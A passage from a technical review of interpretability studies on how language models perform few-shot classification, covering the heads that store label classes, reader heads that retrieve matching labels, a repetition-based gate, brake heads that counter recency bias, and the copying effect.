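In Llama, the class is available at the label tokens mainly in the middle layers. Patching these tokens' keys and values in layers 7–13 shifts the margin by −0.15 nats, and so does patching them in layers 14–20. Layers 0–6 give −0.02 and layers 21–27 give −0.04. The two middle figures add up to more than the full effect, presumably because both bands contain the same information. In the earliest layers the class has not yet reached the label tokens, and by the last layers the heads at the final arrow have already read it. The class is therefore stored later than the first five layers, where Wang and colleagues' cut had most of its effect.

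### The writer heads

Gao and Gao trace the storage to about twenty writer heads in the middle layers (10–23). Each attends from a label token back to the words of that label's sentence and adds the class to the label token's stream. No writer accounts for more than 5% of the effect, while the top twenty together account for 64–92%. Disabling six of the writers had no more effect than disabling six random heads from the same layers. The evidence therefore supports a role for the group, but doesn't show that any single head is necessary.

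The two circuit studies also describe different routes to the label token. In Cho and colleagues' account, information about the sentence gathers at the colon and then moves to the label token, one position later. In Gao and Gao's, heads at the label token read directly from the words of the sentence, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues proposed. Both routes may exist. A count of heads that attend to the preceding token would miss a head that attends to the sentence, and direct reading would explain why blocking the route from the colon lowered Llama 3 8B's score by only 3.4 points. Blocking each route separately in the same model would show how much each contributes.

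For a given task, the writers add information along a single direction in the residual stream, and this direction is the same whether the label is foo or bar. With two classes, a key needs only one number, which could be positive for good experiences and negative for bad ones.

This makes it possible to store a class by hand. Gao and Gao added the direction to label tokens in SmolLM3, on prompts whose classes the model does not connect with the labels on its own. They set the query's class in the same way. Adding the direction at layer 16 raised the margin by 0.37 nats, and spreading the same total over layers 12, 14, 16 and 18 raised it by 0.56. When they doubled the total, the single-layer gain fell to 0.20 and the spread-out gain rose to 0.69. They take this as a sign that each layer reworks what the previous one wrote, and that a single large addition misses most of this reworking.

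Some classes never get stored, however many examples the prompt holds, such as whether a word has an even or odd number of letters, or what its third letter is. None of these classes was linearly readable at the arrow in any layer, so the writer heads may have had nothing to copy. Gao and Gao acknowledge that this is only a correlation. But when they wrote a class direction into both the query and the labels of the examples that shared its class, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Writing it into only one of the two places changed little. The later heads could therefore use the classification to find the right label once Gao and Gao supplied it, even though the model had not made it itself.

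## How the query finds matching examples and copies their labels

A head at the final arrow can use the classes stored at the label tokens only if it has the query's class to compare them with. In the foo and bar prompt, the model must classify the sentence about the hotel as a complaint and move that class to the arrow. Heads in the upper layers then compare it with the classes stored at the four labels, attend mostly to the two "bar" labels and copy them. Later layers turn the copies into a higher logit for "bar".

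### The query's class

Gao and Gao located the first step by patching. They replaced the query with a sentence of the other class, which lowered Qwen's margin by 1.33 nats, and then patched activations at the final arrow. The outputs of all the attention heads in layers 21–29 accounted for 1.10 nats of the drop. Two heads, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23, accounted for 0.53 nats, or 40% of the full drop, while random pairs of heads from the same layers accounted for less than 0.05. Two weaker heads of the same kind put 79% and 59% of their attention on the words of the query sentence, which suggests that the class information comes from those words.

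The direction these heads write is almost perpendicular to the one the writer heads store at the label tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. A reader head can still match the two because it multiplies the stream at the arrow by W_Q and the stream at the label by W_K before comparing them. For each reader, some direction at the arrow raises its score for labels of one class over labels of the other. For the readers in layers 24–29, these directions span a space that contains 64% of what the two heads write, compared with 4% for a random space of the same size. If there is a shared space of the kind Nanda proposed, it therefore lies inside the heads, after these multiplications, and not in the residual stream itself.

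To find out what uses this query code, Gao and Gao repeated the patch while holding later components at their original values. Holding the query vectors of layers 24–29 fixed reduced the effect from −0.53 to −0.14 nats, and holding those of layers 24–35 fixed reduced it to −0.04. Almost all of the code's influence passes through the query vectors of later heads. The other two models have no such dominant pair. The computation is spread across more heads in SmolLM3, and from layer 10 to layer 27 in Llama.

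### The reader heads

A reader head is an upper-layer head that attends more from the arrow to labels of the query's class than to other labels. It fits Nanda's definition of a few-shot learning head, with "relevant" narrowed to mean "of the same class". About ninety of Qwen's 1,152 heads are reader heads.

Gao and Gao chose twenty reader heads using one set of prompts, then ablated them on a new set with twelve examples per prompt. This lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. In Llama, ablating twenty reader heads lowered the margin by 0.56 nats on prompts of the same length. With six examples per prompt, where Llama's margin is small even before ablation, the effect was too small to detect.

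Patching gives a better estimate of how much passes through these heads. When one sentence in the prompt changed class, Qwen's margin moved by −1.80 nats with rare words as labels and by −0.95 with labels such as foo and bar. Copying over only the outputs of the twenty readers at the arrow moved it by −1.08 and −0.54, or about 60% as much. The other seventy readers may carry some of the rest. The twenty readers that Gao and Gao chose in SmolLM3 carried the whole effect, and those in Llama carried about half.

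### A formula for the attention

A reader divides its attention by an ordinary softmax, so its attention to the matching labels should follow a simple expression. Let N be the number of labels in the prompt and n the number that match the query. Set the score of a mismatched label to zero, and call the score of a matching label L and that of the sink S. The other positions together contribute a fixed amount R to the denominator. Then:

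```
attention on matching labels  =  n·e^L  /  ( n·e^L  +  (N − n)  +  R  +  e^S )
```

In an invented example, a prompt has 12 labels, 6 of which match. A match scores 2, a mismatch scores 0, and the sink scores 3. No other positions contribute.

```
6 matching labels       6 × e^2  =  44.3      63%
6 mismatched labels     6 × e^0  =   6.0       8.5%
the sink                1 × e^3  =  20.1      28.5%
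total                               70.4
```

The head copies from the matching labels about seven times as strongly as from the others. A higher sink score makes the head copy less overall, but it weakens copying from both groups by the same fraction, so the ratio and the winning label stay the same.

The formula only regroups the terms of a softmax, so it would hold for any head on a single prompt. Gao and Gao make the stronger claim that each head's constants, L, S and R, stay the same when the prompt changes. S and R enter only through the sum R + e^S, so the data can determine only L and that sum. They fitted L and the sum on prompts with twelve examples split evenly among two, three, four or six classes, which gives six, four, three or two matching labels. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of the 140 Qwen heads that put at least 3% of their attention on labels,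 and for 124 of 125 in Llama. An error of 0.1 is a lenient standard for the more diffuse heads, which put only a few hundredths of their attention on the matching labels. It is a more meaningful test for the sharpest heads, which put 0.6–0.8 there with two classes and about 0.45 with six.

Gao and Gao then used the same constants to predict attention on held-out prompts with one example per class. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama, and the predictions were close for the sharp readers.

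The formula failed on longer prompts. With eighteen examples, the median error rose to 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, about double the study's own limit of 0.07. For more than nine heads in ten, the formula predicted too much attention to the matching labels. It errs in this direction because adding examples increases the labels' part of the denominator but not the sink's. In the illustration, the same scores with 18 labels and 9 matches would give the matches 70% of the attention and the sink 21%. Qwen's sharpest readers instead put 34–36% of their attention on the sink at both prompt lengths, however many labels matched. One reader in layer 29 put 18% of its attention on the matching labels when there were six and 19% when there were nine.

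If the sink kept a fixed share of a head's attention and the rest was split among the labels, attention to the matching labels would depend on the proportion that match. It would be the same for six matches in twelve as for nine in eighteen, but would still rise from two in twelve to six in twelve, as it does in the fitted prompts. Gao and Gao can describe these fixed shares but cannot yet explain what keeps them fixed. On this evidence, extra examples spread roughly the same attention over more labels rather than making a reader retrieve more.

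### From the readers to the answer

The reader heads copy the labels to the arrow but contribute little to the answer directly. On Qwen's twelve-example prompts, the average margin was 0.68 nats. Attention heads in the last six layers directly contributed 0.66 of this and heads in layers 21–29 only 0.14, while the late MLP layers subtracted 0.11. When the class changed, the margin moved by −1.33 nats. The heads in the last six layers contributed −1.12 to this change, and the MLPs contributed +0.25.

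Gao and Gao call the late heads copiers because they turn the information the readers collect into logits. To test that link, they patched the readers' outputs again while holding the inputs of the late layers at their original values. Holding the inputs of the late attention heads removed between a quarter and a third of the effect. Holding those of the late MLPs as well removed another 30–40%, and the last third went directly from the readers to the logits. The copiers are therefore one of three routes from the readers to the logits. SmolLM3 has the same three routes, but in Llama, holding these inputs removed none of the effect, so its readers appear to reach the logits directly.

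A stricter test is to keep only the heads with known roles and check whether the model still favors the right answer. Gao and Gao did this at the arrow in Qwen, replacing every other head's output there with its output on a different prompt that used the same pair of labels. Keeping 79 heads reduced the margin from 1.14 to 0.67 nats for rare-word labels and from 0.55 to 0.27 nats for labels like foo and bar. Keeping a random set of about the same size left little or no margin. Keeping a larger set of 189 heads gave a higher margin than the intact model, because many of the heads outside that set normally reduce the margin.

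This test changed only the processing at the arrow, not at the label tokens, so the result supports the account of how the model reads the labels but doesn't test how it stores the classes. The result also depends on what replaces the heads' outputs. When Gao and Gao used average outputs from ordinary text instead, their chosen heads did no better than random ones.

### Why one head is not enough

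Ablating any single reader in Qwen lowers the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao explain this by the limited strength of each head's output. A head can directly add at most the product of its attention to the labels, the size of the difference between the two labels after its value and output matrices have acted on them, and the sensitivity of the logits to that difference. In Qwen, no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. A change of 1.3 nats needs at least four, because one head's contribution can go from +0.2 to −0.2. The actual numbers are higher, with 14 heads accounting for half of the change and 46 for 80%.

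The limit applies to direct contributions, but most of the readers' influence passes through later layers, so the limit alone does not explain why there are ninety readers. One prediction based on the limit was that removing the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3–0.5 nats. The result supports this only weakly, since the margin fell by 0.16 nats, with an interval that includes zero.

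Amplifying a few readers does not fully make up for losing the others. Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats when the labels were rare words. When they then multiplied the output of the remaining three by four, the margin was still 0.46 nats below its original level, and multiplying by eight lowered it further. The other readers must therefore supply something that these three lack.

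One possible reason for having so many reader heads is that they average out each other's errors. A single reader scores a matching label only 0.2–0.4 nats higher than a mismatched one, while its scores for individual labels vary by about 0.5 nats. One head is therefore unreliable on any given prompt, and many heads with partly independent errors would do better. Gao and Gao instead take the difference in scores as proof that one head can already tell the classes apart, and conclude that a weak signal doesn't explain the large number of heads. They leave open why training distributed the work as it did.

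### Retrieval in a subspace

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion about the retrieval step using different methods, mostly in the larger Llama 3 and on tasks with two to six classes.

Each head's W_Q and W_K project the residual streams at the final colon and at a label token onto a low-dimensional subspace, where the head takes their dot product, so it compares only part of what the streams contain. Cho and colleagues argue that the choice of subspace makes retrieval work. When they compared the full residual streams directly, without any head's matrices, little of the resulting attention went to the correct labels. The average over all the heads in a layer was also low, and only some heads did much better. The streams contain plenty of information unrelated to the task, such as wording and position, which obscures the class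 when everything is compared at once.

Cho and colleagues' evidence for the good heads is less strict than it looks, because for each input they report the most accurate of the layer's 64 heads, and one of those will often favour the right labels by luck. They also find that more than half of the heads that attend strongly to labels do not qualify as attending to the correct ones. The threshold for correct labels is lower in proportion to the number of classes, so a head that attends strongly but evenly to all the labels could pass it. The heads that qualify overlap considerably, but not completely, between datasets. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model has some general retrieval heads and others that it uses for particular tasks.

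They also plotted the labels in the form one of the best heads uses to compare them. Adding a second example considerably changed how attention would divide between the two classes, while adding a sixteenth changed it very little. They suggest this is why accuracy levels off as a prompt gets longer, since a new example probably falls among those already there. The fixed attention budgets in Qwen are consistent with this explanation.

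### What remains when retrieval is cut

Cho and colleagues also cut the retrieval step in Llama 3 8B, where four examples raise accuracy by about 18 points. The table shows how many points accuracy changed when the cuts began at the first layer.

| Attention cut | First quarter of layers | First half | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colons to their example sentences | −5.0 | −15.8 | −30.6 |
| Final colon to the query sentence | −13.9 | −21.1 | −28.4 |
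| Labels to the colons before them | −2.2 | −3.5 | −3.4 |
| Final colon to the labels | −5.1 | −10.0 | −10.2 |

The last row is the retrieval step. Without this step, the model still gets about 58% right, nearly 8 points more than with no examples. So somewhat more than half of the examples' benefit depends on the final colon reading the labels directly, and the rest comes through other paths.

In Llama 3 8B, cutting this connection in the first half of the layers hurts performance as much as cutting it everywhere, but in Qwen3-4B the readers are in the upper half. Both results can be right if the late readers in Llama 3 8B need something that earlier heads bring from the labels, perhaps only that the next word should be one of those labels. The ablation removes any such information along with the match itself.

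Cho and colleagues list three bypasses. In one, the residual stream can carry the encoded query directly to the output, where the model decodes it as it would without examples. This works for labels such as "positive", but it can't distinguish "foo" from "bar". In another, several copies of the circuit may run in parallel, with different heads in the same layer carrying out different steps.

The third bypass goes through the earlier colons. A prompt with four examples contains a prompt with three, so when the model processes the colon of the fourth example, it is already retrieving an answer from the first three. The final colon can copy from that result without reading a label. Cutting the attention between colons in every layer lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, so this route has a small effect. None of these cuts stops earlier examples from helping the model encode the query, and that help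 may account for more of the remaining benefit.

Retrieval also cannot supply a label that is missing from the prompt. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that if models only copied labels, they would fail whenever none of the examples had the correct one. The models that Cho and colleagues tested on such prompts were still right about a third of the time, so when the labels are ordinary words, some correct answers must come from elsewhere.

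### Learned similarity and kernel regression

Two earlier papers describe the same retrieval more generally, as a vote in which examples are weighted by their similarity to the query. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) treats W_Q and W_K as the two halves of a learned similarity measure. W_Q encodes the query at the last position, W_K encodes each example at its label, and the dot product of the two encodings is the similarity. In machine learning, this is called a two-tower model, and learning a good similarity measure is called metric learning.

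Their first case is a GPT-2 Large prompt that labels "love" and "like" as "bar" and "eight" and "two" as "foo", then leaves "one" for the model to label. They translated the vectors of one head in layer 22 into the nearest vocabulary words. The value vectors at the labels became variants of "bar" and "foo". The key vector after "love" became words such as "kisses" and "happiness", and the one after "two" became "three", "twelve" and "sixteen". The values therefore held the labels, and the keys held the examples. Gao and Gao later found the same division by patching.

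Yu and Ananiadou then looked for important heads in Llama-7B and GPT-J, using five datasets with sentences labelled foo or bar. Zeroing the parameters of six heads in each model cut accuracy where the answer was foo, and zeroing six others cut it where the answer was bar. On average, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 24.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because zeroing each set biased the model against one label. Without its six "foo" heads, Llama was almost never correct where the answer was foo, but its accuracy where the answer was bar rose from 89% to 99%. The heads clearly promote particular labels, but the ablation does not show that they find the right examples, since a model that had only lost the ability to answer foo would score the same.

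The attention weights are better evidence on that point. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the answer became bar, attention to the foos fell by 22% in Llama's foo heads, and attention to the bars rose by 91% in its bar heads. But in all these prompts the two examples of the query's class came last, so a head that simply attended more to recent labels would have shifted its attention in the same direction.

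Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, start from statistics instead. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new case as a weighted average of known outputs:

```
ŷ  =  Σ_i y_i K(x, x_i)  /  Σ_i K(x, x_i)
```

Here x is the query, x_i and y_i are the input and label of example i, and the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Attention has almost the same form, with value vectors in place of the labels and exponentiated scores in place of K.

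They prove that, under certain assumptions, an ideal predictor would behave this way. They assume that the training text comes from many hidden Markov models, one for each task. Each model moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. As the number of examples grows, the predictions of exact Bayesian inference approach the kernel formula, apart from an error that depends on how far the task's text differs from the training text as a whole. In this theorem, K compares what two inputs imply about the hidden state. The formula suits a transformer better than the exact calculation does, because one attention layer can take a weighted average, while the exact calculation needs a chain of matrix multiplications that lengthens with every example. But the theorem is about an ideal predictor, and experiments are needed to show whether a trained model does the same.

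To check this, Han and colleagues computed the vote for each of the 448 heads in GPT-J, using the head's attention to the examples as K. On sentences from film reviews, the best head's vote matched the model's answer 89% of the time, and on five other tasks the best heads matched it 63–84% of the time. Because these heads were the best of several hundred and the experiment changed nothing in the model, a head could match the answer without having caused it.

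Both accounts predict, for example, that a label with more examples should get more votes, and Yu and Ananiadou found that removing one foo example lowered the total attention to the foos. The accounts differ on whether order matters. In kernel regression, an example counts the same wherever it appears, because the order of terms doesn't change a sum. Han and colleagues say they cannot explain why models are sensitive to the order of examples, as they are known to be, and Cho and colleagues raise the same objection. In the two-tower account, the query and key vectors encode position, among other things, so the same example can count for more when it is closer to the query.

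They also differ on what makes an example similar. Han and colleagues treat two inputs as similar if the model, reading each one alone, would predict similar words to follow. The GPT-J heads that best reconstructed the answers tended to attend to examples that were similar in this sense, though the correlations were low. Similarity would then be a matter of degree, so if the query is about a hotel, a complaint about a hotel should count for more than a complaint about soup. A learned measure can also be graded, but a head could just as well learn to ignore everything except the class.

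In Gao and Gao's control experiment, replacing an example with another sentence of the same class left the margin almost unchanged. This result fits a measure that responds only to class, but it also fits one that responds to each sentence's similarity to the query. A random replacement will sometimes be closer to the query than the original and sometimes further away, so the average effect would be near zero in both cases. Sorting the replacements by their similarity to the query would distinguish the two.

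The query code is harder to match to the theorem's kernel, K, if K is taken literally. K applies one encoding to both inputs and gives the same value in either order. In Qwen, the query's class and the stored classes lie along almost perpendicular directions, and the heads need separate matrices to align them. This is closer to a two-tower model, which has a separate encoder for each input, than to one shared encoding, although a kernel could still describe the result of the comparison.

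### Larger models and other tasks

Researchers have directly tested reader heads only in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time in the upper half of four Qwen3 models and counted those whose removal lowered the margin. They found 70 at 0.6 billion parameters, 48 at 1.7 billion, 89 at 4 billion and 103 at 8 billion. They searched 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the two larger ones, so the share of heads that mattered did not grow with model size. The largest effect of removing a single head fell from 22% of the margin to 15%. Cho and colleagues measured attention in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, on up to six classes, but ran their ablations on the 8-billion-parameter model.

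Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, studied a task without labels, giving models sequences of random tokens built from repeated chunks. If the chunks are "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", then a follows c in the second chunk but b follows it in the third, so a head that attended equally to every token that had followed c would often predict the wrong one. In three Qwen2.5 models of up to three billion parameters, some induction heads in later layers learned over the course of the sequence to attend to tokens that had followed the current one in the right kind of chunk, but those in earlier layers did not. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance performance and severely impaired the largest, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

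These later heads also depend on earlier ones for the context. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Saanum and colleagues removed a head in layer 13 that attends to the preceding token. An induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for those in the right context. This resembles the division between writers and readers, with a type of chunk in place of a class. The sequences have no separate examples or labels, so the experiment shows that models can retrieve by context in a wider range of settings, but not that the same heads handle both these sequences and few-shot prompts.

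In other tasks, the examples don't contain the answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines prompts that follow the pattern A, B, A, where the model has to complete a new case by repeating its first item, so copying an earlier answer would give the wrong token. The circuit for this task has heads that turn tokens into abstract variables, heads that continue the pattern over those variables, and retrieval heads that recover the actual token. When the researchers took the activations of the last two groups from a ten-example prompt and patched them into a prompt with no examples, accuracy rose from 1% to 56%. Given those activations, the heads could therefore complete many cases without any examples to read.

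## What turns the retrieval on and what biases it

The reader heads can contribute almost nothing even when the prompt contains an example that matches the query. Gao and Gao found that the model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

Fewer matching labels might explain part of this, since each one adds to the attention the group receives. But the model could also retrieve a label that appeared only once, as long as other labels in the prompt repeated. Retrieval therefore seems to depend on the whole prompt. Gao and Gao traced it to whether any label repeats, and call the signal that carries this information the gate.

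### Why a reader needs a default

Because its attention weights must sum to one, a reader with nothing worth copying falls back on the attention sink. In the invented example with twelve labels, six of them matching, raising the sink's score from 3 to 6 changes the shares of attention as follows:

```
                        sink at 3     sink at 6
6 matching labels         63%            9.8%
6 mismatched labels        8.5%          1.3%
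the sink                  28.5%         88.9%
```

The head copies from both groups less than a sixth as strongly, so a closed gate weakens the answer without reversing it.

The softmax also limits how a gate can work. Information about the whole prompt comes together at the final arrow, after the labels and the sink, so a signal there can't change their keys or values. It can change the query vector at the arrow, which is used to compute every attention score, and so raise or lower the sink's score relative to the labels' scores.

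Gao and Gao argue that models need such a switch because most text contains no examples, and a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. (A small model they trained from scratch developed a gate only when training penalised retrieval from prompts without repeated labels.)

What the readers copy from the sink has some effect on the answer when the gate is closed. In Qwen, the sink is the first word of the prompt. Setting its value vector to zero in the reader layers lowered the margin by 0.33 nats on prompts without repeated labels and made no measurable difference on the others.

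### How repeated labels open the gate

To isolate the effect of repetition, Gao and Gao built pairs of four-example prompts that differ only in their last two labels. In one prompt every label appears twice, and in the other every label appears once. For the foo and bar prompt, such a pair would look like this:

```

repeated     unique
The bread was stale and the tea was cold ->  bar         bar
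We laughed the whole way home            ->  foo         foo
My train was two hours late again        ->  bar         vex
The children loved every minute of it    ->  foo         baz
The hotel lost our booking               ->
```

The two prompts don't isolate repetition perfectly, because complaints in the second have two labels, bar and vex, which also makes the labels less consistent. Other findings suggest that repetition itself matters. Retrieval was poor with one example per class, where the labels are consistent but do not repeat, and the heads that start the signal respond to repeated tokens.

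Qwen has sixteen of these duplicate-token heads, in layers 1–9. Each attends from a label to earlier copies of the same token and writes the result into the label's residual stream. In layers 20–23, other heads attend about evenly to all the labels and bring this information to the final arrow, where it lies along a single direction. Prompts with repeated labels score about +18 on this direction and their partners about −21, and the sign was correct for every held-out prompt.

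Ablating the sixteen heads lowered the score for repeated labels from 18.3 to −0.3, which closed about half the gap to the score for unique labels. The source of the rest of the gap is unknown. Ablating sixteen random heads changed the score by less than one. In a later experiment that Gao and Gao describe as the same ablation, the score fell only from 18 to 13, so the size of these heads' contribution is uncertain. The later ablation also lowered the margin by 0.28 nats, and adding the direction back at the arrow brought the margin within 0.04 nats of its original value.

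The main test of how the gate works added the direction to prompts with unique labels, scaled to the usual difference between the two kinds of prompt. In three readers, this lowered the sink's score relative to a matching label's by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats, compared with 3 in the invented example. A random direction of the same length changed the score by at most 0.2 nats.

Steering also widened the gap between matching and mismatched labels by 0.34–0.48 nats. But when Gao and Gao instead patched in activations from the prompt with repeated labels, this gap stayed the same or shrank, even though the sink's score changed by a similar amount. The gate therefore mainly affects how much the readers copy and has little effect on which labels they copy.

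The change in attention to the sink accounts for only part of the gate's influence on the answer. With the duplicate-token heads ablated, adding the direction left the margin on unique-label prompts 0.58 nats above its original value, and one sharp reader's attention to the sink fell from 91% to 37%. When Gao and Gao removed the direction from the inputs to the query vectors of twenty readers, but left it everywhere else, the gain fell to 0.43 nats and that reader's attention to the sink rose to 51%. Removing a random direction instead had no effect. At this strength, about a quarter of the gain passes through those readers' query vectors. The rest may pass through other heads that each respond weakly, or through the same readers in a way this test misses.

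The gate is present in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Subtracting its direction on prompts with repeated labels lowered the margin by 0.69–1.35 nats in all four sizes. Adding it on prompts with unique labels raised the margin by about one nat or more in three of them. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the increase was only 0.25 nats, and its interval includes zero.

The gate is much weaker in Llama, which still answers with a label on 67% of prompts with unique labels, compared with 10% for Qwen. Steering also works in Llama and SmolLM3, but ablating the duplicate-token heads has the effect expected from the circuit only in Qwen. Some of Llama's induction heads even seem to keep the gate closed, since ablating the sixteen with the highest induction scores moved the readers' attention from the sink to the labels.

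### Brake heads

Once the gate is open, the readers give higher scores to matching labels that appear later in the prompt. In Qwen, the scores rise by 0.5–0.85 nats from the first label in the prompt to the last. With everything else equal, the last label would get roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first.

A group of 24 heads in layers 22–34 counteracts this. Gao and Gao call them brakes because they lower the logit of the most recent label in the prompt. Ablating all 24 on new prompts with twelve examples raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. But without the brakes, the model preferred whichever label came last.

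If the brakes only opposed the latest label, they would lower the margin when that label was right and raise it when it was wrong. Removing them would then change the average margin very little if both cases were equally common. The large gain from removing them suggests that they also suppress the correct label more generally. This agrees with Gao and Gao's comparison of the brakes to copy-suppression heads, which suppress a token that other heads are copying.

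The balance between the brakes and the readers depends on the number of examples in the prompt. With six examples, the brakes outweigh the readers' preference for recent labels and bias the model against them. With twelve, the two effects roughly cancel. Gao and Gao also report that reordering the twelve examples left the average margin unchanged. This is weak evidence of neutrality, because a bias towards the last label would raise the margin in some orders and lower it in others, leaving the average the same. On half of the prompts, a new order changed the margin by more than a nat, so the cancellation is far from exact on individual prompts.

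Llama has a similar group of heads. Ablating one head at a time never changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but ablating the 24 most brake-like heads together raised it by 1.90 nats. In SmolLM3, three heads account for most of the effect of order.

### Position and frequency

The brakes counteract the readers' preference for recent labels. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* offers one explanation for that preference, based on how the model encodes each example. Cho and colleagues placed the same sentence after different numbers of examples and found that its encodings at the colon were more alike when the positions were close together. The same was true of encodings of different sentences. They infer that a label near the query gets more attention because the information it holds is more similar to the query's. They measured the similarity of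 the encodings but did not test whether changing it would remove the bias.

Yu and Ananiadou found the bias in the attention of the heads they had identified as promoting the labels foo or bar. When they moved the bar examples to the end of prompts that had ended with the two foo examples, the foo heads attended less to the foos and the bar heads attended more to the bars. When they removed the influence of position from these heads' attention scores, attention shifted from labels near the query to distant ones.

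Some difference between the two orders remained after this correction. Yu and Ananiadou attribute it to earlier layers, where the final position collects information from both the examples and the query. They suggest it may collect more from the nearer examples. The query side of the comparison would then be biased towards recent examples before a retrieval head computed any score.

The correction also reduced the effect of example order on accuracy less than its effect on attention. Across orders, the standard deviation of the attention scores fell by about 40% in Llama-7B and 38% in GPT-J, but the standard deviation of accuracy fell by only 23% and 11%. Most of the sensitivity to order therefore comes from something other than position in those twelve heads.

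These explanations are largely compatible. Early layers can make nearby encodings more alike, a reader's scores can add a preference for recent positions, and the brakes can lower the logits of recent labels. The model's answers would show whatever bias remains. Yu and Ananiadou selected heads that increase the probability of a label, so their search would have missed any brakes. However, the three studies used different models, and none measured all three effects together. Removing the positional part of the readers' scores in Qwen, with and without the brakes, would show how much of the bias the brakes cancel.

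A label can also gain an advantage by appearing more often. Cho and colleagues suggest that this bias comes from heads that attend to labels without distinguishing their classes, because these heads copy every label about equally and so favour the most frequent one. Yu and Ananiadou tried to correct it by amplifying what their heads copied from the rarer label. Dropping one example then changed accuracy 29% less in Llama-7B and 15% less in GPT-J, so, as with order, most of the effect remained.

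### The copying effect

A model can also give too much weight to an example that closely resembles the query. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) named this the copying effect in *Z-ICL*. They had GPT-J classify product and business reviews, with examples chosen either at random or to be as similar to the query as possible. Replacing the correct labels with random ones made little difference to accuracy when the examples were chosen at random, but lowered it a lot when they were chosen for similarity.

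A more extreme test included the query itself among the examples. GPT-J gave the label attached to this copy 90.8% of the time when the label was correct and 73.9% when it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%. With ordinary, correctly labelled examples, GPT-J is wrong on only about 16% of this dataset, so one mislabelled copy can make it answer wrongly where it would usually be right.

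A vote weighted by similarity predicts this result. Suppose six examples belong to the query's class, and a reader gives five of them a score of 2 and the sixth, which is nearly identical to the query, a score of 4. Before the softmax normalizes the weights, the sixth has a weight of 54.6 and the other five together have 36.9. The nearest example would outweigh the rest even if all five had the other label. If no example stood out, random labels would tend to cancel, and the model would have to rely on what it had learned about the words in training.

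A reader that responded only to class would count all six examples equally. The copying effect is therefore some evidence that similarity is graded, as kernel regression assumes and a learned measure allows. The gate and the brakes should do little to prevent this copying. The gate would open because random labels repeat about as often as correct ones. The brakes oppose the most recent label, which may not belong to the nearest example.

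The identical-example test is only indirect evidence about reader heads, because an ordinary induction head could match the repeated wording without comparing meaning. Lyu and colleagues also used the channel method, which compares how probable the query's text is after each label. With this method, the model copies the text that followed a label, instead of copying the label that followed a text as a reader head does.

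Their attempt to prevent copying provides some evidence for the usual setup, in which the model predicts the label from the text. They took sentences similar to the query from a large collection of text and gave them random labels. In the modified version, they instead used the sentences next to those in the collection and replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great", so that a copied label would not be one of the permitted answers. These changes raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 53.9% to 64.8% on three film-review datasets, but only from 59.9% to 61.6% on six others.

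Copying the nearest example is often a good strategy when its label is correct. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that similar labelled examples can classify a text without a language model. Better accuracy with similar examples therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a general rule from them. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) puts the query among the examples, as Lyu and colleagues did, and treats a model's failure to copy the supplied label as a sign of an annotation error. This can work only if the model copies unsuitable labels less readily, as GPT-J and GPT-NeoX did.

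*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows a rule stated in the prompt or copies the nearest example. The prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The examples include a word for one big thing, ending in "-or-um", but none for many big things. When asked for many big wugs, a model that follows the definitions would answer "wug-or-nak", and one that copies the closest example would answer "wug-or-um".

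Of 17 models, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the probability it shared with the answer that followed the definitions, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the definitions. Blocking attention to the closest example's conflicting ending changed the balance more than blocking attention to the word "many" in the models that copied, but less in those that followed the definitions.

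This test shows that a similar example need not determine the answer when the prompt offers another way to reach it. The closest example is correct for its own word, so the test does not show how a randomly labelled neighbour would affect these models' answers. Disabling the five heads that most favoured the copied answer reduced its probability but did not remove the preference for it.

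## Heads that search the examples and heads that summarise the task

A reader head can only copy a label that is already in the prompt. That is enough for foo and bar, but not for a prompt like this one, where the answer ("sweet", say) appears nowhere:

```
hot   -> cold
big   -> small
early -> late
salty ->
```

Language models often complete such prompts correctly, so they must do something besides copy labels. According to a rival account of few-shot performance, certain heads condense the examples into a summary of the task (here, "give the opposite"), and later layers apply it to the query. The query then doesn't have to resemble any particular example.

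### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started with a crude test. They ran GPT-J on a set of antonym prompts and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. They then added this average at the same place while the model read a new word in a prompt with no examples. The model gave the word's antonym 24.3% of the time.

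To find the heads responsible, they compared intact prompts with prompts whose answers they had shuffled:

```
intact             shuffled
hot   -> cold      hot   -> late
big   -> small     big   -> cold
early -> late      early -> small
salty ->           salty ->
```

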